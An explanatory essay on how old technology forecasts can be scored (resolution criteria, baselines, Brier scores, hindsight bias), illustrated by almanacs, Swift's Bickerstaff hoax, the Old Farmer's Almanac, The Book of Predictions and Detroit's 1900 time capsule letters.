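# How past generations predicted future technology, and how accurate they were

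## What counts as a prediction and how an old one is scored

People have been writing down predictions of future technology for centuries, in almanacs, sealed letters, magazines, books and expert surveys. Many of these predictions gave dates, and a good number of those dates have passed, so readers can now check them. Governments plan ten to fifty years ahead when they build schools, renew cities or order weapons, as Gordon and Helmer (1964) pointed out in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, an expert survey for the RAND Corporation, a California research institute. Such planning relies on intuition about the future, so it helps to know how reliable that intuition has been.

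Old predictions are hard to score because people can interpret them differently. Two people can grade the same list very differently if one takes "flying machines for everyone" to mean cheap airline tickets and the other takes it to mean a car with wings.

### Predictions, stories, hopes and warnings

A claim about the future counts as a prediction for scoring if its author presented it as true or likely and it could turn out false, which excludes a lot of writing about the future.

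Fiction is the obvious borderline case. Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" describes networked home computers and something like a search engine. Commenters under *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post about how well past futurists did, argued over whether it counts. One thought it wrong to credit a story that never claimed to be a serious prediction. Another noted that the pulp magazines printed so much varied science fiction that a determined reader could find a match for almost any later invention. The second objection seems stronger, because even if Leinster intended the story as a prediction, one match among thousands of stories is weak evidence of foresight.

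Hopes and advertisements are easier to set aside. An inventor who writes that cheap aircraft ought to end war has not claimed that they will. A company that sells kitchen robots has a reason to announce that every home will soon have one, whether or not its managers believe it. A scorer can still mark the announcement right or wrong, but the result is poor evidence of anyone's judgement.

Warnings are harder to score, because a warning that works prevents what it predicts. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer model to project population, industry and resources. According to EBSCO's *Club of Rome Issues The Limits to Growth*, the modellers ran the simulation several times with different social choices and never aimed at exact predictions. Greenpeace's *Limits to Growth 50 Years Later* quotes Donella Meadows, the lead author, later recalling the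 team's reasoning: "if you tell people there's a disaster ahead, they will change course." Such a warning predicts what will happen if nobody acts, so it is fair to score it only if nobody did.

Gordon and Helmer also distinguished "forecasting", which meant mapping out several possible futures, from "predicting", which meant naming a single one. But in their own summary they called the survey's results predictions, and later scorers have graded them that way.

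### Feasibility, adoption and effects

One sentence about a technology can contain several claims that deserve separate grades. A prediction about airships, for example, could include a claim about feasibility (engineers could build a steerable craft lighter than air), one about adoption (armies and passengers would go on using such craft in large numbers), and one about effects (fleets of them would capture cities and sink navies). The feasibility claim was right. According to one commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, nearly every author who wrote about how airships would change the world got the effects wrong. The commenter blamed details such as wind drag and the strength of the frame, which are hard to foresee from a prototype.

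The post describes a similar general impression, that past futurists were fairly accurate about what would be technically possible, at least when they respected known physics, but often too optimistic about dates. They also seemed to have little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which working inventions would sell. This impression came from wide reading without any counting, so it is a hypothesis. A single overall grade can't test it, because marking "airships will rule the skies by 1950" as simply wrong discards the part that was right.

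### Dates and rules

The *horizon* of a prediction is the time between making it and the date it is about. Gordon and Helmer took "long-range" to mean roughly ten to fifty years, and ten years is still the usual threshold. Predicting over longer horizons is generally harder. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored judgements from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Errors grew with the horizon on both topics, but about two and a half times faster for borders. Accuracy therefore doesn't fall at the same rate for every topic, though the sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

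*Resolution criteria* are the rules that decide whether a prediction came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), an essay for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, includes two forecasts that illustrate them. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million (ppm) by 2000. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988.

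Anyone can check the first. NOAA (2024), the US agency for oceans and atmosphere, publishes annual averages from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. They show 369.71 ppm in 2000, and the level did not reach 380 until 2005. Taken literally, the forecast was wrong. But it was less than 3% too high, 28 years ahead, so a scorer who allows a 5% margin would count it as a hit. Either rule is defensible if the scorer chooses it before seeing which answer it gives.

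The 1964 prediction about weather forecasting includes no such number, and Muehlhauser asked what accuracy counts as "reliable". Time's *Weather* called short-term forecasting "relatively reliable" and three-day forecasts reasonably accurate, but said accuracy declined rapidly after that. Scorers will mark the prediction correct if they judge it by forecasts of tomorrow's rain, but may not if they judge it by forecasts of next week's.

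This claim has a second problem, which is visible only in the original survey. The range "between 1972 and 1988" began as a measure of how much the experts disagreed, but it had become a deadline by the time it appeared in the list that Muehlhauser quoted. Gordon and Helmer had asked each expert for the probability that reliable forecasts would arrive in various periods, then calculated the year by which that expert thought the chance had reached 50%. The median year was 1975. A quarter of the years fell before 1972 and a quarter fell after 1988.

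Tetlock and colleagues use what forecasters call the clairvoyance test to catch vague wording in advance. A question needs rewriting if someone who could see the future perfectly would still have to ask what it means. "Will Israel be a nuclear power?" fails because Israel has a nuclear arsenal that it does not admit to. Tetlock's team instead asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion to back the declaration.

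Some claims are hard to treat this way. For those, Muehlhauser described a fallback, which is to name a judge in advance and forecast what the judge will decide. It appears in the footnotes to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a fuller copy of the same essay. The forecasting site Metaculus used this method for a question about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would decide the answer, with three physicists to break a tie. The drawback is that the forecaster has to predict the judges' psychology as well as the physics.

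### Hit rates and baselines

The *hit rate* is the number of correct predictions divided by the number that a scorer could judge right or wrong. If four of ten predictions are right, four are wrong and two are too vague to judge, the hit rate is 50%. This is the most common summary of an old forecaster's record, but it means very little on its own.

Weather forecasters learned in 1884 that a high percentage of correct forecasts does not prove skill when the event is rare. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how J. P. Finley, a US Army sergeant, forecast tornadoes that spring for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that predicting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

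Gilbert's lazy forecaster is a *baseline*, a simple method whose score a real forecaster has to beat. Finley scored lower overall, but he did have skill. Tornadoes occurred in fewer than 2% of all cases, so 100 random tornado forecasts would have been right about twice, while Finley's 100 were right 28 times. His "no tornado" forecasts were right 99% of the time but contained much less information, since that outcome was nearly certain anyway.

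The same reasoning applies to technology. Suppose two people in 1900 each made twenty predictions and got ten right, a hit rate of 50%. If well-informed readers of the day would have given each of the first person's predictions one chance in twenty, chance alone would produce about one success, so ten is astonishing. If the second person made predictions like "cities will have more electric light in ten years", of which nineteen in twenty normally come true, ten successes is much worse than someone with no insight would be expected to achieve.

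For quantities, the usual baseline is *extrapolation*, or extending the past trend. Carbon dioxide stood at 315.98 ppm in 1959 and 327.46 in 1972, and a straight line through those two points reaches about 352 in 2000, roughly 18 ppm too low. The forecast of 380 was closer, at about 10 too high, and the forecaster evidently expected the rise to speed up, as it did. Common Dreams (2014) reports a rival estimate of about 400 ppm from the same period, some 30 too high. That forecaster also correctly expected the rise to speed up, but the estimate missed by more than the straight line did.

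### Confidence and the Brier score

A hit rate also ignores how sure the forecaster was. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and results: of all the claims a well-calibrated person makes at 70%, about 70% come true. The standard measure that takes confidence into account is the *Brier score*, from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In its modern form, the score for one prediction is

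$$(f - x)^2$$

where $f$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. (Brier's original version also added the squared gap for the event not happening, so its numbers are twice as large.)

If a forecaster gives each of ten predictions a 90% chance and five come true, the penalty is $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ for each success and $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$ for each failure, an average of 0.41. A second forecaster who gives each of the same predictions a 50% chance averages 0.25, because the penalty is 0.25 whether or not a prediction comes true. Both have the same hit rate, but the first has a worse score because they were overconfident.

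The arithmetic behind the gap is simple. If a fraction $q$ of the claims come true and the forecaster always says $p$, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The last term penalizes miscalibration. Here it is $(0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. It is zero only when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by using only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

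Calibration isn't the whole of good judgement, though. Saying 50% about everything is well calibrated here and also useless. A third forecaster might sort the ten claims into five likely ones and five unlikely ones:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Claims that came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.41 |
| Cautious | 50% for all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
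| Discriminating | 80% for five, 20% for five | 4 of the first five, 1 of the second | 0.16 |

The second and third are equally well calibrated, but the third can also tell likely claims from unlikely ones, which is what most people want from a forecaster.

Brier scores also need a baseline. Tetlock and colleagues scored 42 nuclear-weapons questions with a 25-year horizon, 21 from 1988 and 21 from 1997, mostly about the same countries. The answer was yes for only 5 of them (Pakistan and North Korea twice each, India once), so a person who put the chance at zero every time would have scored about 0.12. That is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but it requires no knowledge of the countries.

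### Which predictions people remember

Selection bias enters before any scoring starts. Believers in long-range forecasting can list a few old predictions that look prescient, and sceptics can list a few that failed badly. Muehlhauser found that most arguments on the subject went this way. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at long-range forecasting and warned against choosing those famous for getting something big right.

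Scorers can avoid picking favourites by using a list somebody else drew up. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* recounts how Luu, a programmer, took his futurists from Wikipedia's page of well-known ones and graded those whose predictions were old enough to check. Such a list may still favour correct predictions, since a futurist may be well known because of a striking success. A better sample takes every prediction in a given book, magazine or survey. Even then, the hit rate leaves out whatever nobody predicted. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* considered these omissions worse than the errors, and named home computers, the web and antibiotics.

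People who score old predictions are subject to *hindsight bias*. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The classic experiment is in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprint 2003). Students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, on average. Those who were told that the British had won, and were asked to judge from the same account, gave it 57.2%. In each of 24 such comparisons, across four stories, people who were told an outcome rated it likelier than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

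Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. Even if the effect is smaller than Fischhoff measured, it can mislead anyone scoring old predictions. A forecast of television sounds obvious to a reader who grew up with television. The scorer therefore has to judge how surprising a claim was from documents of the time, just as the straight line for carbon dioxide used no measurement later than 1972.

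### Muehlhauser's seven obstacles

Muehlhauser looked for a track record of long-range forecasts that Open Philanthropy could use in its own planning. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), he had already checked some of the forecasts in one famous book. For the wider search, he read the few studies that pool many forecasts and commissioned another. He mainly found that it is hard to learn much from this evidence, for seven reasons.

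1. Many forecasts are too vague to judge. Besides the weather example, he cites one from 1983 that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms".
2. Some precise forecasts are still hard to check. One from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The researchers who looked it up found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.
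3. Forecasters rarely put a number on their confidence. They wrote "possibly" or "likely", words that different readers take to mean very different probabilities, so nobody can work out a Brier score.
4. There is usually no baseline. Nobody polled ordinary educated people on the same questions at the time, and often there was no past trend to extend.
5. Forecasters had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results.
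6. When one method does beat another, it is hard to say why, because the studies were not randomised experiments.
7. The results may not carry over to other forecasts. Tetlock's earlier work on expert judgement used carefully worded questions with the possible answers set out in advance. A grant officer at a foundation dashes off a forecast while filling in a form.

The first two bias the sample as well as shrinking it. The remaining forecasts tend to be about things that government agencies were already measuring, such as population, fuel economy or carbon dioxide. Claims about new kinds of machine drop out more often, since nobody had yet settled what to call the machine or how to measure it. This is a serious problem for technology forecasts, because the most interesting ones are the most likely to be scored "unclear".

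Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be graded fairly if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. The study he had paid for treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to some odd verdicts. In the Open Philanthropy footnotes, he advised against drawing major conclusions from it. These problems don't show that long-range forecasting fails. The foundation planned to keep recording its own long-range forecasts, with probabilities, and wait until they could be checked.

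## Almanacs and their yearly predictions

An almanac was a cheap yearly publication that combined a calendar with predictions for the months ahead. In seventeenth-century England, almanacs came as single sheets to pin on a wall or as small books. Printers produced about 350,000 to 400,000 a year, according to the Emmerson Collection, a website on early English books, and a copy cost a penny or two, according to History of Information's *Almanacs*. From 1603 the Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, held a monopoly on them. The Grub Street Project, a website about that trade, ranks almanacs with the Bible and the Book of Common Prayer as the company's most valuable property.

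Early almanac-makers predicted weather, disease, wars and the deaths of important people, but seldom technology. Their record therefore can't show how well anyone foresaw inventions, but it is good evidence of how people sold predictions and how sceptics learned to check them.

### How the astrologers worked

William Lilly was the most successful English almanac-maker during the civil war of the 1640s, selling up to 30,000 copies a year. He based his predictions on the positions of the planets, which astronomers could calculate years ahead, and on traditional rules about what those positions meant for people. In the title of his almanac for 1650, *Merlini Anglici ephemeris*, he promised monthly predictions from "several eminent conjunctions of the planets". A conjunction occurs when two planets appear close together in the sky. Saturn and Jupiter have one about every twenty years, and astrologers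 thought it influenced events until the next. In *Englands Propheticall Merline* (1644), Lilly used the conjunction of 1642–43 to make predictions up to 1663, including when England could expect peace.

Astrologers had separate rules for eclipses, and Lilly gave readers a "short method" for judging them in *Annus tenebrosus, or The dark year* (1652). In the tradition going back to the Greek astronomer Ptolemy, the part of the zodiac where an eclipse fell determined which countries it would affect, and its length determined how long the effects would last.

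The astrologers correctly named the Monday of the 1652 solar eclipse, but they had also led people to expect extraordinary darkness, and the day turned out bright. The pamphlet *Black Munday turn'd White* (1652) ridiculed Lilly and his fellow astrologer Nicholas Culpeper over the "Egyptian darkness" that never arrived.

Culpeper's forecast for England was harder to refute. Folger Shakespeare Library's *Black Monday Great Solar Eclipse 1652* places it among several special publications on the eclipse, and *Black Monday* (2022), an article on the same event, quotes its prediction that in 1653 the country would be "molested with a consuming pestilence, and troubles, with a change of government". Oliver Cromwell did expel Parliament that April and became Lord Protector in December. There was no great plague, and London's next one came in 1665. Almost any year would have brought "troubles". Two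 of the three predictions could be counted as correct, including the most important one. But a well-informed reader would have expected another change of government without an eclipse, because England had executed its king only four years earlier and its army and Parliament were already quarrelling.

### The Bickerstaff hoax

In early 1708 the satirist Jonathan Swift published a set of predictions while posing as Isaac Bickerstaff, an honest astrologer embarrassed by incompetent colleagues. Swift complained in *The Bickerstaff-Partridge Papers* that these colleagues' predictions "will equally suit any age or country in the world", such as "This month a certain great person will be threatened with death or sickness."

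Swift explained why an almanac could safely predict that some notable person would be "threatened" with death or "sickness" in a given month. By his count, the kingdom had at least two thousand people of note, many of them old. If only 3% of them died each year, that would be 60 deaths, or five a month, and the chance of a month without one would be less than 1%. Because the prediction also covers sickness and the mere threat of death, it avoids even that small risk.

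Another stock entry warned of plots that "may in time be brought to light". The astrologer took the credit if somebody uncovered a plot, and could otherwise say it was still secret. Almanac-makers also printed prayers for King William's safety, which would look like foresight if he died and ordinary piety otherwise. Because they wrote their almanacs in advance, some almanacs still contained prayers for William months after his death.

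Bickerstaff promised to do better by giving names and dates. He first predicted that a raging fever would "infallibly" kill John Partridge on 29 March, at about eleven in the evening. Rumbold (2021), in *Predictions for the Year 1708*, describes Partridge as a best-selling almanac-writer and radical Whig propagandist, so Swift, a Church of Ireland clergyman, may have disliked his politics as well as his astrology. Bickerstaff also gave dates for the deaths of a French cardinal, Louis XIV and the Pope, and invited Partridge to "hoot me for a cheat" if any important detail proved wrong.

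At the end of March a second pamphlet announced that Partridge was dead. Its narrator puts the death at about five past seven by his watch, which makes Bickerstaff's prediction wrong by almost four hours but otherwise "exact enough". The dying Partridge also confesses that almanac-makers leave the weather predictions to the printer, who copies them from an old almanac. In another spoof, written as Partridge's reply, an undertaker's man arrives to measure the house for mourning cloth and the sexton asks about the grave.

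The real Partridge protested in his almanac for 1709 that he was alive. Bickerstaff answered with a "vindication", which argued that Partridge was dead, partly because no man alive could have written such stuff.

Swift had made a prediction that anyone could check by knocking on a door. Almanac-makers avoided such predictions. In his words, they "leave to the reader the business of interpreting". But the sequel also shows the risk of letting a predictor report his own results. Bickerstaff's boasts about his past record had the same weakness. He said he had foretold a battle to the hour in sealed papers, which only his friends had seen.

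### Testing the Old Farmer's Almanac

The Old Farmer's Almanac, which Robert B. Thomas founded in the United States in 1792, still prints weather forecasts for the year ahead. Keating's *How Accurate Is The Old Farmer's Almanac?*, on the publisher's website, explains the method. Thomas believed that sunspots, which are magnetic storms on the Sun, affected the weather on Earth, and he devised a secret formula. His successors compare past solar patterns and weather with current solar activity, and say they have updated the technology. They don't publish the formula, so outsiders can test only the forecasts.

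The editors claim to be right about 80% of the time. Keating defines this as correctly predicting whether a season's temperature and precipitation will be above or below a 30-year average. For the winter of 2025–26, the editors gave themselves 83.3% for temperature and 94.4% for precipitation, or 15 and 17 of 18 regions. Coin flips would get nine right on average.

That was a good winter for the forecasts, but the 18 regions are not independent tests. Neighbouring regions share weather, so one correct guess about a large dry area can produce many hits. A coin toss is also too easy a baseline for precipitation. A few very wet seasons pull the average up, so someone who always predicts "drier than average" will usually be right more than half the time. The editors also scored their own forecasts, using one representative city in each region.

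Independent checks have found the Almanac much less accurate. In 1981 John Walsh and David Allen of the University of Illinois examined 60 monthly forecasts at 32 places across the country. University of Washington's *On the Weather Forecasts made by the Old Farmer’s Almanac* (2010) reports that they found the Almanac had the direction right 50.7% of the time for temperature and 51.9% for precipitation. The same article describes a test of winter months in the Pacific Northwest from 1990 to 2002. The correlation between forecast and actual departures from normal was about zero for temperature and about −0.2 for precipitation, so the precipitation forecasts tended slightly toward the opposite of what happened.

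A more demanding baseline is *climatology*, which means forecasting the long-term average for each month. McNulty (1990) used this baseline in *Almanac Forecasts*, a study for the National Weather Service. He compared seven years of the Almanac's monthly forecasts for the central Great Plains with measurements at Topeka, Kansas. The Almanac's temperature forecasts were off by 5.30°F on average, compared with 3.99°F for the long-term averages. Its precipitation forecasts were off by 1.71 inches, compared with 1.45 inches. The Almanac missed the temperature by more than 10°F in 13 of the 84 months, while the long-term averages did so in three.

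Topeka is warmer and wetter than the region as a whole, but McNulty used regional averages for the baseline too, so both sets of forecasts had the same disadvantage. He reported a statistically significant difference at the 5% level for temperature but not for precipitation. However, his figures show that he compared average errors, in which misses above and below cancel out. That tests whether one set of forecasts runs colder or drier than the other, not which is more accurate. The sizes of the errors are better evidence, and for temperature they clearly favour the long-term averages.

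These three checks used monthly forecasts, but the editors' 80% refers to whole seasons. Jan Null, a consulting meteorologist, came closer to testing their claim by grading seasonal forecasts for 16 regions. According to Weather Underground, the forecasts for the summer of 2005 got both temperature and precipitation right in only one region. Coin flips would be expected to get both right in about four regions, and a forecaster who was right 80% of the time on each would get both right in about ten. One summer is too little evidence to judge the claim, but Null also found mostly poor results in the other seasons he graded.

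The Almanac's editor was unmoved by a bad winter in 2014. Skeptic's *Meteorological Myths of Farmers Almanacs* recounts an older story, possibly a legend, about how the Almanac got its reputation. An early edition carried a prank forecast of summer snow. When New England then had a freezing summer, Thomas announced, "I told you so!" and claimed the prediction as his own.

### The Book of Predictions

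*The People's Almanac*, a best-selling American reference book of 1975, opened with predictions by psychics and a summary of their past records. Donnelly (1983), in *People's Almanac Predictions*, added up those records and counted 67 predictions right, 45 wrong and 7 partly right. He then checked the 72 new predictions that had come due by the end of 1981. Four were right, 66 were wrong and two were partly right or too vague. One of the correct predictions was that Russia and the United States would remain leading powers. Criswell, a psychic who claimed 86% accuracy, got none of his 18 right. Donnelly suspected that the earlier records left out many failures, and the drop in accuracy is hard to explain otherwise.

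David Wallechinsky and Irving Wallace, who edited that almanac, produced *The Book of Predictions* (1981) with Amy Wallace. It also included predictions from scientists and other experts. A reviewer for the American magazine RAIN (1981) counted some 4,000 predictions with "no unifying methodology". But many gave dates, and many were about technology.

One contributor expected at least half of American households to have a computer that could handle their accounts and taxes by 1986. *Danny Wallace on analysing predictions about the future*, a magazine column, lists this among the book's near misses. Such a computer was already feasible, but half of households did not have one until around 2000, about fourteen years late. Fox (2025), in *The Book of Predictions*, quotes another forecast from the book, that magnetic-levitation trains would be the standard way to travel between cities by 2000.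 Engineers have built such trains, and Shanghai opened a line to its airport a few years after 2000, but they have not become standard in any country. A third forecast was that doctors would revive a frozen human by 1990, which nobody has yet done.

The novelist Philip K. Dick's entry is harder to grade. Futility Closet's *Behind Schedule* (2014) lists his prediction that in 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union would agree to build "one vast metacomputer" as a source of information for the whole world. Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web that year, but it involved no treaty and no central computer. Dick also wrongly expected colonies on the Moon and Mars by 1997.

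Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer and biochemist, expected work on solar power stations in orbit to have begun by 2000, according to Marginal Revolution's *Isaac Asimov predictions from 1981* (2024). Bertie Catchings, a psychic from Texas, predicted that satellites would beam solar energy to Earth as microwaves by 1992. Engineers had been discussing such satellites since the late 1960s, so both may have got the idea from the same news.

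In *The Book of Predictions Fifteen Years Later*, Tuerkheimer and Vyse (1997) systematically scored all 93 predictions that had come due in the psychics' chapter of the original book, and 51 by seven experts. The predictions covered politics and society as well as technology. They counted a prediction as a partial hit if some of it was right or if the event happened late.

| Group | Predictions | Hits | Hits and partial hits |
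|---|---|---|---|
| Seven psychics | 93 | 6 (6%) | 13 (14%) |
| Seven experts | 51 | 8 (16%) | 18 (35%) |

The difference was statistically significant only when partial hits were counted along with full hits. The experts' individual scores in the last column add up to 19, which changes little. Asimov got none of his three predictions right. Willard Libby, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had no full hits in eight predictions. He wrongly predicted that long-range weather forecasts would be accurate by 1990.

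The experts' lead probably doesn't reflect better foresight. Tuerkheimer and Vyse noticed that the experts made fewer and more cautious predictions and kept to their own fields, while the psychics promised a railway tunnel from Dallas to Chicago and a cure for nearly all cancer. Easier predictions come true more often, whoever makes them. The study had no baseline to separate the effect of foresight from that of easier predictions, and the researchers chose which experts to include.

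Poor results did little harm to some of the psychics' careers. Two of Catchings's 20 predictions fully came true, yet a Dallas newspaper called her "the best in the business" in 1993. C. Eugene Emery Jr., a science writer, graded tabloid psychics every year. When someone asked him about the forecasts for 1994, which included an earthquake that would turn Florida into an island, he answered, "I predict that it won't happen." That answer would have been correct for at least 80 of the psychics' 93 predictions in the book.

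## Letters to the future from Detroit in 1900 and the American bicentennial in 1976

A time capsule preserves bad predictions along with good ones, because nobody can remove a letter once the box is sealed. The editors of an almanac, by contrast, could leave a psychic's failures out of the next edition. The letter writers also expect to be dead before anyone checks, so they don't need to protect their reputations by being vague, but they have little reason to be careful.

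### The Detroit Century Box

In December 1900, Mayor William Maybury of Detroit asked 56 prominent residents to write letters to the people of 2001. He put the letters in a metal box and closed it at midnight on 31 December. Mayor Dennis Archer opened the box at a concert hall on the last night of 2000, according to the Detroit Historical Society's *Future Friday*.

Maybury assigned each writer a subject. Dalton (2012) catalogued the box's contents for the society's museum in *Detroit Anniversaries Collection*. Only about ten of the 56 assigned titles are plainly about the future. Most are about history or the city as it was in 1900, including its parks, banks and churches. Three letters were missing from the box, including one on the water supply.

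In his own letter, Maybury (1900) mostly asked questions, and he said that he and the others wrote their prophecies "with hesitation and doubt". Trains from Detroit then reached Chicago in under eight hours, and he asked how much faster people would travel in 2001 and whether they could telephone foreign countries. Trains still took more than five hours in 2000, but planes took about one. Telephone service across the Atlantic began in 1927.

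Several letters contain hopes, advertisements or warnings instead of predictions. David Boyd (1900), the statistician of a trade union council, greeted the wage workers of the next century, "if there be any", and hoped that they had defeated the big business trusts. Samuel Stephenson, a physician, wrote about "Biopathy", which regarded the body as an electric battery with twelve indestructible elements. He said it would be the only system of medicine within a hundred years, and that a child with a plentiful supply of the elements would live past 140. The longest verified human life is 122 years. The letter reads like a sales pitch, so its errors are weak evidence of how well doctors of the time could forecast.

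William Carson (1900), who ran Detroit's grain exchange, warned that unless Congress took over the railways, telegraphs and telephones, a struggle between capital and labour would follow that "may shake the fabric of our republic". Congress took control of them only briefly, around the First World War, and Detroit did have bitter strikes in the 1930s. But the word "may" makes the claim almost impossible to prove wrong, like the almanac entries that Swift mocked.

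### How many people would live in Detroit

Two of the writers showed their arithmetic, so it is possible to see where they went wrong. James E. Scripps (1900), a newspaper publisher, began with the past trend. Detroit had grown by nearly 60% per decade for forty years. At that rate it would have had about 32 million people by 2000, which he evidently didn't believe. He therefore halved the rate to 30% per decade until 1950, and halved it again to 15% for the following fifty years. His figures imply a starting population of about 290,000:

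$$290{,}000 \times 1.3^5 \approx 1.08 \text{ million in 1950}$$

$$1.08 \text{ million} \times 1.15^5 \approx 2.17 \text{ million in 2000}$$

He thought Detroit's population in 2000 was more likely to be above this figure than below it. If the city kept growing 30% per decade for the whole century, it would reach four million, which he called "not improbable" as long as no war or pestilence intervened.

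Orrin Baldwin (1900), the president of a company that made harrows, started from factories. Detroit had about 2,000, and he assumed that the number would grow by 1% a year:

$$2{,}000 \times 1.01^{100} \approx 5{,}400$$

Baldwin wrote "about 5000" factories, although he also meant to include suburban factories that the city would have absorbed by then. He may have rounded down, or he may have added a flat 20 factories a year, which gives 4,000, and allowed another 1,000 for the suburbs. He then assumed that these factories would employ 500,000 people, or 100 each, and that every worker would support five inhabitants, including himself, which gave a population of 2.5 million.

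He did not explain either ratio, though together they matter more than the growth rate. In his forecast, the number of factories rises less than threefold while the population rises more than eightfold. If there had already been five inhabitants per factory worker in 1900, the average factory would have had about 30 workers, so he was assuming that factories would more than triple in size.

Other people simply guessed. Mayor Maybury had lunch with the city's police commissioners on 31 December. In the letter they signed (Maybury, Fowle and colleagues, 1900), he and one commissioner predicted a population of 1.5 million, and two other commissioners predicted 2.5 million.

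The census counted 285,704 people in Detroit in 1900, 1,849,568 in 1950 and 951,270 in 2000. Wayne, Oakland and Macomb counties, which contain the city and most of its suburbs, had about 427,000, 3.02 million and 4.04 million in the same years. The table compares the forecasts with the city and three-county counts for 2000.

| Forecast | People | Against the city | Against the three counties |
|---|---|---|---|
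| Mayor and one commissioner, at lunch | 1.5 million | 58% too high | 63% too low |
| Scripps, main estimate | 2.17 million | 128% too high | 46% too low |
| Baldwin, and two commissioners at lunch | 2.5 million | 163% too high | 38% too low |
| Scripps, upper estimate | 4 million | 320% too high | 1% too low |

The mayor's guess over lunch was the most accurate forecast for the city, and the upper estimate from Scripps was the least accurate. The ranking is reversed for the three counties.

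Scripps was projecting the city's population, and Baldwin wrote of what would lie "within the city limits", so a literal test of their predictions would use the city. But both wrote when Detroit was still annexing its neighbours. Edwin Abbott (1900), who sold real estate, told his readers that by 2001 the suburbs had surely "ceased to exist" and become part of Greater Detroit, even Trenton, 16 miles from City Hall. The city did annex one of the suburbs he named, Delray, in 1906, but it stopped expanding in the 1920s, and Trenton, Wyandotte and Grosse Pointe are still separate. The metropolitan area is therefore probably closer to the place these writers imagined, although the three counties cover nearly 2,000 square miles, much more than even Abbott described.

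The forecast for 1950 is more useful because it was too low for both the city and the three counties. Scripps expected 1.08 million people on both his main and his upper path, but the city had 1.85 million and the three counties had 3.02 million. The population grew much faster than he assumed in the first half of the century. In the second half, the counties grew much more slowly than 30% per decade. The two errors canceled out, so his near-perfect forecast of four million for 2000 was mostly luck.

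### Canada, airships and pneumatic tubes

Everyone at the mayor's lunch agreed that the United States would annex Canada. Baldwin expected Ontario to become a state, and Abbott pictured the American flag flying over Windsor, across the river. Carson hoped the country would add 25 states to the 45 it had. It has since added five, none of them from Canada.

This prediction looks like extrapolation from recent news. The United States had taken Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines in 1898, and one of the lunch guests had commanded a ship at the battle of Manila. Several people made the same prediction, but their agreement adds little support because they read the same newspapers and some of them were at the same lunch.

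The technology predictions also began with things in the news. Count Zeppelin's first airship had flown that July, and Baldwin predicted that airships would carry most of Detroit's factory goods. Clements Library's *The Quarto* describes other local interest in flight, including a writer, Lyman Stowe, who planned to test his own flying machine, and postcards with aircraft pasted into the sky over Detroit. Baldwin added that "discrimination against Detroit shippers" would end, presumably because airships would compete with the railways. If "airship" can mean any flying machine, Baldwin was right that airships could carry freight. The prediction that they would carry most factory goods was wrong under any definition, because most of those goods travel by rail or by truck, and trucks became the railways' competitor.

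The police commissioners made the box's most famous prediction. Fowle, Phelps and colleagues wrote that officers would send prisoners to the station "through pneumatic tubes, flying machines, or some similar process". New York's post office had been sending mail through tubes since 1897, and Maybury's letter mentions "promising experiment" with compressed air. The commissioners assumed that a machine that carried letters would also work for people. Hour Detroit's *Detroit’s Bicentennial Medal* (2017) used the tubes as its example of what the box contained.

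The same letter contains a much better prediction, that police would have a way to arrest desperate criminals without firearms or any other deadly weapon. American police forces now carry Tasers and pepper spray, although they have kept their guns. The Detroit Historical Society left this out of its published selection, and did so openly, because it had set out to show five writers whose predictions were "not quite fulfilled". It also left out some of the better predictions by the others:

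- Baldwin expected people to make power from the sun's rays, which they do, though solar power was still negligible in 2001.
- He expected Detroit to adopt standard time. Abbott had dated his letter "10 P.M., Local Time", and the city gave up local time within about fifteen years.
- Scripps expected ship canals to bring ocean vessels to Detroit's wharves within "a few decades". The St Lawrence Seaway opened in 1959, later than he thought, and Detroit never became a seaport to rival Boston.

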